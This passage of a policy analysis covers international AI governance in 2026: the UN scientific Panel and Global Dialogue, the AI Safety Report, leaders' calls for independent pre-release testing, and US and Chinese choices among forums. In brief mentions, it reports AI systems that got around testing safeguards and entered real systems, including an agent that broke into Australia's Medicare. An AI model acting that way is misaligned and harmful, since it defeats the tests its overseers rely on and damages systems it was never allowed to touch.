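McNeil more broadly criticised the Panel's view of AI adoption as political. In his reading, the Panel treated the worldwide spread of AI as inevitable and asked how poorer countries could take part, but not whether they should. It warned that a few companies had too much power, but also encouraged countries to attract private investment in data centres. McNeil argued that this would leave them dependent on the same companies, since a locally owned data centre may still run on Nvidia chips, American cloud services and OpenAI's models.

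The Panel in effect replies to McNeil by defining balance as evaluating data without a bias towards optimism or pessimism. This doesn't answer McNeil's point, because someone still has to decide which opportunities and risks to evaluate. A better defence is that the General Assembly made that choice when it told the Panel to cover both. The Panel also gave a warning similar to McNeil's, that countries relying on foreign models may lose practical control over standards and safeguards.

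McNeil also complained that the Panel recommended no reforms to redistribute control over computing power, data and talent. Such a recommendation would have broken the rule against prescribing policy, so the complaint is about the Panel's mandate. But the Panel can't fully defend itself with that rule while it also supports a global fund and a UN platform. Its defence would be stronger if it either described several options for each problem, including ones the UN would not run, or proposed none.

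### Does the Safety Report need a worldwide mandate?

The Safety Report attracts more criticism for its origins than for any lack of scientific independence. Pouget and colleagues pointed out that only a few dozen countries, mostly rich, had taken part in the interim version, and that the UK had set the procedures alone. The report's focus on risk also reflected what those countries cared about. Ireland's representative on the advisory panel added a short dissent about its "excessively negative" tone.

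The 2026 edition's advisers came from about as many countries, although India's technology minister wrote one of the forewords. These governments joined a process that Britain designed, and most UN members have no part in it. According to Bengio, the United States declined to sign the final version.

Giving 193 countries a say in who writes a report doesn't make its findings more accurate, but it can make the report easier to use. A diplomat from a country that did not take part in the Safety Report may find it easier to quote the UN Panel, whose work can't be dismissed as British. This advantage is limited because governments chose the Panel's members but did not endorse its findings. Neither report has the kind of backing that the IPCC gets from line-by-line approval by governments.

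Other international documents on AI safety are appearing alongside the two reports. The Singapore Consensus (2025) lists research priorities that scientists drew up after a conference in Singapore, so it competes with neither report. A planned report on AI safety in the Global South could overlap more, because the Panel already covers many of the same concerns, such as AI systems' poor performance in African languages. It would add most if its writers collected new evidence from countries that researchers have neglected.

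The Safety Report's future is uncertain. Its first mandate was for one year, and Britain kept it going for a second edition. In February 2026 Bengio pledged continued support for independent assessments of this kind, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). Neither he nor the British government seems to have announced a third edition. On the same schedule as the first two, it would come out in early 2027, a few months before the Panel presents what the UN's press office calls its "first comprehensive report". United Nations (2026) gives only the year for the Panel's report. Without a third edition, the Panel would have to rely on older evidence from the Safety Report or do much more of the detailed work on advanced AI itself.

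## Does the scientific and technical work shape political negotiations?

In one political process, the UN's Global Dialogue, the UN Panel must present its scientific findings every time governments meet. No political process guarantees a role for technical work on testing. Independent testing still became a political demand in the autumn of 2026, when two groups of leaders called for it. Incidents and warnings from company executives seem to have influenced those leaders more than the institutes' work or either scientific report did.

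### How the Panel reports to the Dialogue

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Panel had an hour in the opening morning's plenary to present its preliminary report, between the opening ceremony and the first government speeches.

The Panel published its report only five days before the Geneva meeting, too late to influence the agenda. The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, had been consulting governments and other groups since January. Ministers could quote the report, but their officials had little time to rethink the planned statements. The Panel had first met only in March, so the Geneva meeting is a weak test of whether its work can shape negotiations.

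The Safety Report has no reserved place in any negotiation. According to Digital Watch, Bengio discussed the 2026 edition with digital ministers and officials in New Delhi on 20 February, on a panel that included the then director of the British institute. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, Teo (2026) was answering one of the report's senior advisers, who asked how to turn the report's point about adapting evaluations to different cultures into usable tools. That exchange was probably more practical than the hour in Geneva, but the ministers were not negotiating, and no rule requires governments to repeat it.

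### What happened at the first Dialogue

More than 3,000 people took part in the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gave higher figures of more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. Both counts include most of the UN's 193 members. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, described the United States as outside the meeting or on its edge.

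The co-chairs organised the discussions around four themes:

- the opportunities of AI and its social, economic, cultural and technical effects
- the gap between countries in access to AI and the capacity to use it
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- human rights.

The General Assembly's resolution had listed safe and trustworthy systems first. Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, read the new order of topics as a sign that the organisers saw limited access to AI as the main problem. The order may also reflect what most governments asked to discuss, since more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa.

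Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy, called the meeting a "dialogue of dialogues", according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. He meant that governments and experts already working on AI elsewhere could exchange what they know. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, said the aim was to connect existing initiatives, not duplicate them. During the preparations, participants could suggest which initiatives the Dialogue should build on and what it could add. Aneja and Gupta gave the organisers credit for raising the problem of overlapping meetings so early, but found it unclear how much the suggestions would count.

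The co-chairs published their summary in September. They saw four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build countries' capacity, not just their access.
2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist, and closing them needs investment and cooperation.
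3. Everyone involved must consider human rights, and above all the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to bring existing initiatives together.

The Panel's main warning, that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities, is missing from these four points. Delegates did hear it. IISD (2026), a think tank that reports on UN meetings, opened its account of that week in Geneva with the warning, and Aneja and Gupta wrote that the conversations there acknowledged the gap. The co-chairs apparently did not think governments agreed firmly enough on the warning, or on what to do about it, to list it as common ground.

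They were more open about disagreement than UN summaries often are, writing that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Those topics cover most of what governments would need to settle: which kinds of AI to deal with, which problems to tackle first, and which bodies should do the work.

Aneja and Gupta mainly criticized the UN's lack of authority to turn such discussions into enforceable commitments. They argued that many of the harms under discussion were already well documented, so another forum for describing them adds little. They wanted the Dialogue to separate questions that still need debate from those with enough evidence, and to use the second group to set clear expectations for companies and governments. The Panel could help sort the questions this way without prescribing policy. The enforcement they also wanted is much further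 off, because governments gave the Dialogue no power to enforce commitments and one of the most important governments hardly took part.

### What the second Dialogue must produce

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The President of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, on 16 October 2026. Their predecessors only had to write down what they had observed, but the new co-chairs must hold consultations in which governments "agree on common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These understandings will go to the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

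The General Assembly has not mandated any Dialogue after the one in New York. Governments will therefore decide at the September review, about four months after New York, whether the meetings continue, and the quality of the common understandings may be their best evidence. If the co-chairs work by consensus, as UN negotiators usually do, any government that dislikes a sentence can delay it. The likely result is a short list of broad priorities.

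Joris de Mooij's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) argues that the co-chairs should use the Panel's work as a "scientific compass" for the consultations and the structure of the meeting. They can do so this time because the preliminary report is already out and the Panel has begun to publish short briefs on single subjects. The Panel can narrow disagreements about facts, such as how reliable safeguards are. It can do much less about "institutional forms", because governments that disagree about a new body mostly disagree about who would control it and who would pay.

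South Korea's diplomats could bring the Network's guidance into the consultations by asking their own institute for it. South Korea belongs to the Network and hosted the meeting in July 2026, whereas neither of the first two co-chairs came from a Network member.

### The leaders' call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, at the start of the UN's annual gathering of leaders, Norway's prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finland's president Alexander Stubb published a short appeal. Its full text is in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders made three requests:

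- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene governments when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability.

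Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The written request is more modest, since a body that "enables" verification would not necessarily have inspectors. The call is also non-binding and creates no agency, thresholds or testing regime, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

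Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. Most were European, including those of Germany, Spain and Denmark, but leaders from Australia, Canada, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates also signed. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Nine more countries signed soon afterwards, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*, which still listed the US and China as absent in late October.

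Half of the Network's members signed at the launch (Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU), and half did not (the United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea). Those that did not sign included the two governments whose institutes have the most experience with unreleased models, so most of the leaders who asked for testing before release run no institute that could do it. Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου* relays a similar observation from the Wall Street Journal, that the countries pushing hardest for global safeguards mostly use AI developed elsewhere and are not home to the leading companies.

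Støre and Stubb hosted a follow-up meeting online on 28 October. CNA counted 22 countries and the European Commission, while the Norwegian government spoke of leaders from 31 countries, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*. Støre said they agreed that governments cannot ignore the warnings about AI. Experts from interested countries will next study how to make AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms.

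Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, proposed that small groups of countries from different regions lead on particular tasks, such as his pilot for reporting incidents. Participation would be voluntary. This is much more modest than an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but a few countries can start without waiting for the United States or China.

### The UK's plans for the G20

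Britain did not sign the call at its launch, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that he wanted the UK to be an "honest broker" and to draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. He said this would be the main focus of the UK's 2027 G20 presidency, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Britain may not have signed because it hopes to broker a deal between the United States and its critics, and joining the critics first could make that harder.

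The United States, China and India are all members of the G20, which gives it an advantage over the leaders' call. But G20 leaders normally adopt texts by consensus, so the group has less room to act without those three countries. President Trump told the UN in the same week that the US would reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned against constraining AI with new structures of global governance. A British text asking for binding tests would probably fail, and one that all members could accept might not go beyond the principles from the OECD that the G20 welcomed in 2019.

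Timing is also a problem, because in 2027 the UN's co-chairs will be seeking common understandings while British officials seek a single set of principles. In many capitals, largely the same diplomats will have to respond to both. The UK could build on whatever governments agree in New York in May. If the two texts develop separately, Burnham's "single set" will add another set of principles to those that already exist.

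### What became of independent testing before release

Governments have discussed this idea since the Bletchley summit. The table follows it through the texts of 2026.

| Text | What it contains on independent testing |
|---|---|
| Safety Report, February | Evidence on the limits of tests and safeguards, with no policy recommendations |
| UN Panel's report, July | A warning that, without standardised outside assessment, safety depends largely on developers' goodwill |
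| The Network's guidance, July | Advice for outside evaluators on how to run tests that a computer marks |
| Dialogue summary, September | No mention among the four areas of convergence |
| Leaders' call, September | "Mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for evaluators |
| Paris call, November | Independent third-party evaluation against standards that national authorities set or recognise |

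The scientists and the institutes supplied a diagnosis and a method, and the leaders turned these into a demand, which neither group had a mandate to make. The idea did not get that far in Geneva, though at least one delegation tried. A United Nations transcript records Costa Rica asking governments to work on several things before the 2027 Dialogue, including multilingual model evaluation and a path towards "mutual recognition of testing, auditing, and certification". Under mutual recognition, one country would accept another's test instead of repeating it. This would help countries without an institute most, and Costa Rica is not in the Network. But the gaps between institutes' scores in the Network's 2024 pilot showed that mutual recognition would be hard to achieve.

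The leaders' call is the strongest of the texts, but its wording is loose. The leaders called on companies to make testing mandatory in protocols that the companies would write themselves. Several companies already require tests under their own policies, but a company can change its policy. It is also unclear whether "mandatory" and "pre-deployment" apply to the independent evaluation or only to the testing. If they apply only to the testing, a developer could test a model itself, release it, and let outsiders examine it later. Only governments can close these gaps, by law, and the leaders did not promise any laws.

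Six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations signed the Paris call for AI safety and security on 9 November. In the text, published as the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories committed themselves to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", with independent third-party evaluation. This gives governments with strict standards something to enforce, but requires very little in countries whose authorities have set none. The commitment covers a model's whole life and doesn't single out the period before release.

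Unlike the September call, the Paris call has company signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut systems down when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments did not sign. BetaKit noted that nobody had yet explained how the signatories would enforce the commitments. The six government signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, of which only Canada and France are members of the Network.

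By mid-November the minimum had shrunk further. According to NDTV's *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"*, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said at a summit of Asia-Pacific countries in Shenzhen that international cooperation should "at a minimum" develop ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents. Carney had signed both texts. He had also discussed such a framework with President Xi Jinping, so he was presumably describing what China might accept rather than giving up on testing.

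### Where the leaders got the idea

The scientific reports came before the leaders' text, but that alone doesn't show that they influenced it, and the leaders had more direct sources. Their text cites AI systems that got around testing safeguards and entered real systems, as well as warnings from "leading scientists and executives". Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that he and Stubb had acted in response to concerns from people at AI companies, according to Anews. He also described how informally the text came about, saying that Carney agreed to join within ten minutes of receiving his message.

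The demand that evaluators get "sufficient access" also has a likely source, a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that companies give independent evaluators access much like an employee's. Amodei published it nine days before the call, and CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* noted that the demand followed his proposal. The leaders could instead have taken the idea from the UN Panel, which had asked in July for trusted evaluators to have deeper access, but they didn't cite the Panel.

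The Panel's brief on AI safety and the loss of human control is unlikely to have prompted the call either, since the two came out at about the same time. According to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026), António Guterres welcomed both together and encouraged outside experts, including those at AI safety institutes, to engage with the Panel. He thereby linked the political, scientific and technical work, which the leaders had not done.

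### Do the texts name the Network, the OECD or the UN Panel?

The leaders' call welcomes "recently launched initiatives" and "existing international mechanisms" without naming any. In October, Wong told the follow-up meeting that countries could draw on the UN Panel's work. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, linked her government's signature to the work of its own safety institute, writing that international cooperation must be backed by practical work.

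The Paris signatories were more specific, recognising that the Network could help make evaluation methods and results "more comparable and accessible" to countries in different regions. This fairly describes what the Network's members have been doing since the 2024 pilot. The signatories also credited the Hiroshima process with laying groundwork for cooperation, five months after G7 leaders left it out of their own texts at Évian. The signatories' list of earlier efforts includes a Security Council meeting on AI and the September call, but not the OECD or the UN Panel.

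Leaving out the OECD could lead to duplicated work. The Paris signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold benchmarking tools, red-teaming protocols and stress-test results. The OECD already keeps a public catalogue of such tools. A second catalogue would add little, but test results in a common format would be new and useful, particularly to the UN Panel, whose first report used few such results.

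Bengio signed the Paris call on behalf of LawZero, the non-profit he founded, so the Panel he co-chairs will at least know about the planned repository.

Three days after the Paris call, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to explore closer cooperation between the UK AI Security Institute and AI Norway. Under the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, this would include sharing best practice on testing and exchanging knowledge of what advanced AI can do. Norway helped to lead the September call without belonging to the Network, so the agreement would give its officials direct contact with people who test the models. The ministers also want British and Norwegian initiatives to support each other in international forums, which could bring the call and the UK's G20 plans closer together.

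## How do the United States and China choose among these bodies?

The United States works on testing with nine partners in the Network, opposes a UN role in governing AI, and leads its own coalition on chips and minerals. China does not belong to the Network, the OECD or the G7. It supports the UN process and has founded an organisation in Shanghai. Since September 2026 the two governments have also discussed AI directly.

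In the two tables below, a dash means that the government does not seem to have given a public reason.

### What the United States does in each body

| Body or text | US conduct | When | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Belongs; was its first chair; hosted the members in San Diego | Since November 2024 | To promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence |
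| OECD AI Principles | Adheres | Since 2019 | – |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Takes part, but G7 leaders left it out of their latest texts | 2023; June 2026 | – |
| Safety Report | Nominated no adviser and declined to sign | February 2026 | – |
| UN Panel | Voted against its members | February 2026 | The UN is exceeding its mandate |
| The Dialogue | Sent a White House adviser | July 2026 | To promote adoption and growth |
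| Leaders' call and Paris call | Did not sign | September and November 2026 | Opposes "globalist" control of AI |
| Pax Silica | Leads | Since December 2025 | To secure supply chains |
| Talks with China | Leads jointly | Since September 2026 | To reduce shared risks and misunderstandings |

Of these bodies, the United States is most active in the Network, which NIST says CAISI founded. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CAISI to develop guidelines for measuring and improving AI security and to help companies write voluntary standards. NIST presents CAISI's work in the Network as part of that task, and says CAISI will use the discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests". This approach has worked quite well so far, because the Network's July guidance builds on CAISI's draft and places no binding duties on the United States.

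CAISI's position at home is weaker. Under the June executive order, the Treasury and the security agencies run the scheme for early access to models, and NIST has only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether this access would feed into CAISI's evaluations or run parallel to them. If it runs parallel, the Network's other members will be working with an American institute that doesn't have all the access its own government has.

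In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 experts whom the Secretary-General had proposed for the UN Panel. It had created the Panel without a vote less than six months earlier, but this time the United States asked for a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members did not vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour alongside Russia and China. Ukraine's delegate supported the Panel and objected only to the Russian expert, whom he linked to a state-owned bank.

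The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, so her objection to UN regulation makes more sense as a prediction, since scientific findings can lead to rules. The Panel's first report called a UN-based platform for talks on AI a promising option.

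More than 60 governments sent ministers to the first Dialogue, in Geneva. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. Sending her let Washington keep a say in a process it wants to limit. This could matter more in New York in 2027, when governments will try to agree on common understandings.

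Pax Silica is the main international AI project that the Trump administration has started. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, rare earths and other materials for AI, and members sign a non-binding declaration. Ten more members, including Germany, the EU, Kazakhstan and Costa Rica, joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The United States and 34 others also signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. The State Department has since offered grants of $1 million to $50 million, beginning with a system to speed up trusted shipments through Panama's ports.

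None of this involves testing models or reviewing evidence, so Pax Silica doesn't duplicate the work of the six bodies. Participants in a July discussion, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, doubted that Pax Silica had much to offer without a public plan. Many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models, after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

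The State Department also wants Pax Silica members to stay out of China's new organisation. Outlook Business' *China Or US?*, citing Reuters, reports that officials drafted a letter warning that members cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". A US official told Reuters that partners "can't have it both ways". The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when the department would send it. Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groups.

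The US administration has preferred a domestic arrangement for AI developers. On 29 September 2026, eight days after the leaders of Norway and Finland published their call, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and NDTV Profit, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and not enforceable in court.

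The accord includes companies missing from the international schemes. Meta and xAI have never filed a report under the Hiroshima framework, and Google and Meta stayed out of the Paris call six weeks later. An agreement with their own government may have suited them better, or they may have found it harder to refuse. External auditors could also provide the checking that the OECD's questionnaire lacks, but other governments would benefit only if the auditors' findings were published.

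### What China does in each body

| Body or text | Chinese conduct | When | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Not a member | Since 2024 | – |
| OECD AI Principles | Not an adherent, but joined the G20 in welcoming principles based on them | June 2019 | – |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Not a member | Since 2023 | – |
| Safety Report | Signed the Bletchley Declaration; nominated an adviser | November 2023; 2026 edition | – |
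| UN Panel | Voted for its members | February 2026 | The Panel should focus on capacity-building |
| The Dialogue | Supports the UN process | 2026 | The UN should be the "main channel" |
| ITU | A state research institute launched a testing initiative at its summit | July 2026 | To pool testing capabilities and resources |
| Leaders' call and Paris call | Did not sign | September and November 2026 | – |
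| World AI Cooperation Organization | Leads | Proposed July 2025; signed July 2026 | To answer "the call of the Global South" |
| Talks with the United States | Leads jointly | Since September 2026 | To keep relations between the two countries stable |

China could hardly have joined the Network, which began as a group of "like-minded governments". China's nearest equivalent to an AI safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which several research organisations launched in February 2025. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. The association gives foreign institutes a Chinese counterpart, but it is a coalition of existing institutions rather than a single government laboratory like Britain's institute.

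The China Academy launched its own testing project in July 2026 at the AI for Good summit in Geneva, run by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The project, called the International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems, invites organisations around the world to pool their testing capabilities and benchmarks. The Network's members do similar work, but ITU was already working on benchmarks, and the initiative is open to organisations in countries outside the Network.

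At the UN, more countries side with China than with the United States. When the United States forced a vote on the Panel's members, Uruguay's delegate expressed regret on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries. China's own delegate urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". In the consultations before Geneva, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A focus on capacity-building also suits China because it draws attention away from the conduct of leading developers, some of which are Chinese.

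Chinese experts contribute to both scientific reports, and Chinese lawmakers appear to have used this kind of work. Participants in the July discussion noted that the Safety Report's categories of misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks now appear in Chinese AI law. They disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risks seriously before seeing evidence of human-level AI.

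### How the World AI Cooperation Organization works

Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, described it as a response to the Global South's wish to narrow the digital divide. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later. By 12 August the Chinese foreign minister was speaking of 38 founding members, none of which belongs to the G7 or the EU.

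Sytnik's *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026), an opinion piece in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes the agreement's terms. Any state may join, and each has one vote on the council. The council aims for consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority, so China has no formal veto. The organisation may deal only with civilian uses of AI. Members settle disputes by consultation, without compulsory arbitration.

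China's influence is more likely to come through the organisation's daily work. The headquarters is in Shanghai, the Chinese government is the depositary of the agreement, and the only permanent bodies are the council and a secretariat. Sytnik points out that nothing limits one donor's share of the budget, and that the agreement doesn't require a public register of donations. The agreement also doesn't set up a permanent scientific body, although the organisation plans to help align countries' rules and technical standards. Members may therefore depend on China for technical advice.

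China's legislature has ratified the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a newsletter relaying a foreign ministry briefing. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026, though it gives the same date for the Russian government's decree accepting it. The organisation has already held its first meeting, in Beijing. Iran proposed a department for AI ethics there, according to the Tehran Times article *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. An Iranian official also condemned the American and Israeli use of AI in war, a subject the founding agreement leaves out. Members may find it hard to keep the organisation to civilian matters.

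Participants in the July discussion saw the launch as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They thought China had helped other countries more by releasing models that anyone can download than through diplomacy. *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, a commentary in The Business Times, argues against dismissing the organisation as theatre, since it doesn't need formal authority to influence how countries use AI. That argument depends on China continuing to share its best models, but Outlook Business reports that China has considered restricting foreign access to some advanced ones.

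António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the signing. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of a governance initiative that President Xi Jinping had proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His support makes it harder to present WAICO as an attack on the UN. Xi has also used the BRICS group of emerging economies, proposing an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform at its summit in New Delhi, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

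### What the two governments agreed with each other

The first official US–China talks on AI under this arrangement took place in September 2026, as part of trade negotiations in the United States (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 21 September 2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led the two sides.

Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical, though the United States called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and China called it an "AI" dialogue. In the quoted passages, neither government defined an incident, set a deadline for warnings or named the officials who would receive them.

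On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the talks to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the two sides had agreed to establish the incident channel, which suggests that it was not yet working.

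Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. Trump and Xi still met on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific countries in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports Xinhua's account, in which Xi spoke of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control but did not mention military decisions specifically. The two sides may have agreed on everything Bessent described, but only he has described it in those terms.

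The two governments set the next round of talks for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Trump and Xi also expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Does the dialogue bypass the other bodies?

The answer depends on the subject. The dialogue takes no military AI work away from the two UN bodies, because the General Assembly excluded military uses from their mandates. The other four bodies do not deal with military AI either.

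In the dialogue, the United States would discuss pre-release testing with China outside the Network, which it helped to found for such discussions. This would come soon after the White House reportedly asked companies to keep new models from the British institute. But China is not a member of the Network, so the United States cannot compare testing practices with it there. The other nine members would lose little if CAISI told them what it learned from the talks. However, neither government seems to have given its testing experts a formal role, and treasury and trade officials may not know which questions to ask.

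None of the six bodies runs an emergency line between governments, so an incident channel would be new, but it would connect only the United States and China. If an agent built in either country broke into a system in a third, as happened with Medicare in Australia, the channel would not oblige anyone to warn the third country's government.

The dialogue does not cover global rules. Asked in September whether it would be a sufficient framework for global AI governance, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the UN should remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump, by contrast, told the assembled leaders on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow it.

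A working dialogue between the United States and China could still help the UN. Participants in the July discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the two countries first cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving open models. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) instead recommends that the UN work around them. It argues that the UN's Dialogue cannot bind the two powers or compete with Pax Silica and WAICO, and will achieve most by helping other countries make their rules and testing methods compatible. The UN can pursue both approaches, since other countries can agree on terms without waiting for Washington and Beijing.

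The link to trade makes the dialogue fragile. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry described the first round as part of the trade consultations. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The link brings in officials with authority and regular meetings, but a dispute over chips or soybeans could interrupt a channel meant for emergencies.

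### Which of these moves are forum shopping?

Most of these moves are not forum shopping in the strict sense, which requires a real choice between bodies that do the same task.

| Move | Best label | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| US votes against the UN Panel's members | Refusal | The UN should concentrate on its core work |
| US sends only an adviser to Geneva | Limited participation | The first Dialogue had nothing to negotiate |
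| US works through the Network | Specialization | Testing needs technical staff and trusted partners |
| US leads Pax Silica | New body in a separate field | Chip supply chains need their own group |
| US signs an accord with developers | Domestic substitute | The companies are American |
| China stays outside the Network | Exclusion | Members share sensitive methods |
| China supports the UN | Limited choice | It does not belong to the OECD, the G7 or the Network |
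| A Chinese institute launches a testing initiative at ITU | Possible forum shopping | ITU is open to all and already works on benchmarks |
| China founds WAICO | Rival body | The UN does not supply computing power or models |
| Both countries open direct talks | Closest to forum shopping | Each needs to know what the other's AI might do |

The United States voted against the UN Panel and also kept its distance from the Safety Report, the obvious alternative. If it had simply wanted a scientific panel it liked better, it would have treated the two differently, so its vote was a refusal to support this kind of work.

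The ITU initiative is harder to classify. China had few other places to take it, since it could not have gone to the Network, and ITU's existing work on benchmarks made it a sensible choice. The Network publishes its guidance, so the China Academy could build on it without being a member. If the Academy instead promotes incompatible methods to ITU's members, the case for calling the initiative forum shopping will be much stronger.

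WAICO is the clearest example of a rival body. Chinese officials call the UN the main channel, and the Dialogue's agenda already includes help with computing power and skills, so China could have made its offers there. Sytnik argues that the UN gives 193 states a place to agree on principles but does not distribute chips, cloud computing or the rights to use models. WAICO might fill part of that gap. But it also aims to align national rules and technical standards, which supplying technology does not require and which the OECD, the G7 and the Dialogue are all trying to do.

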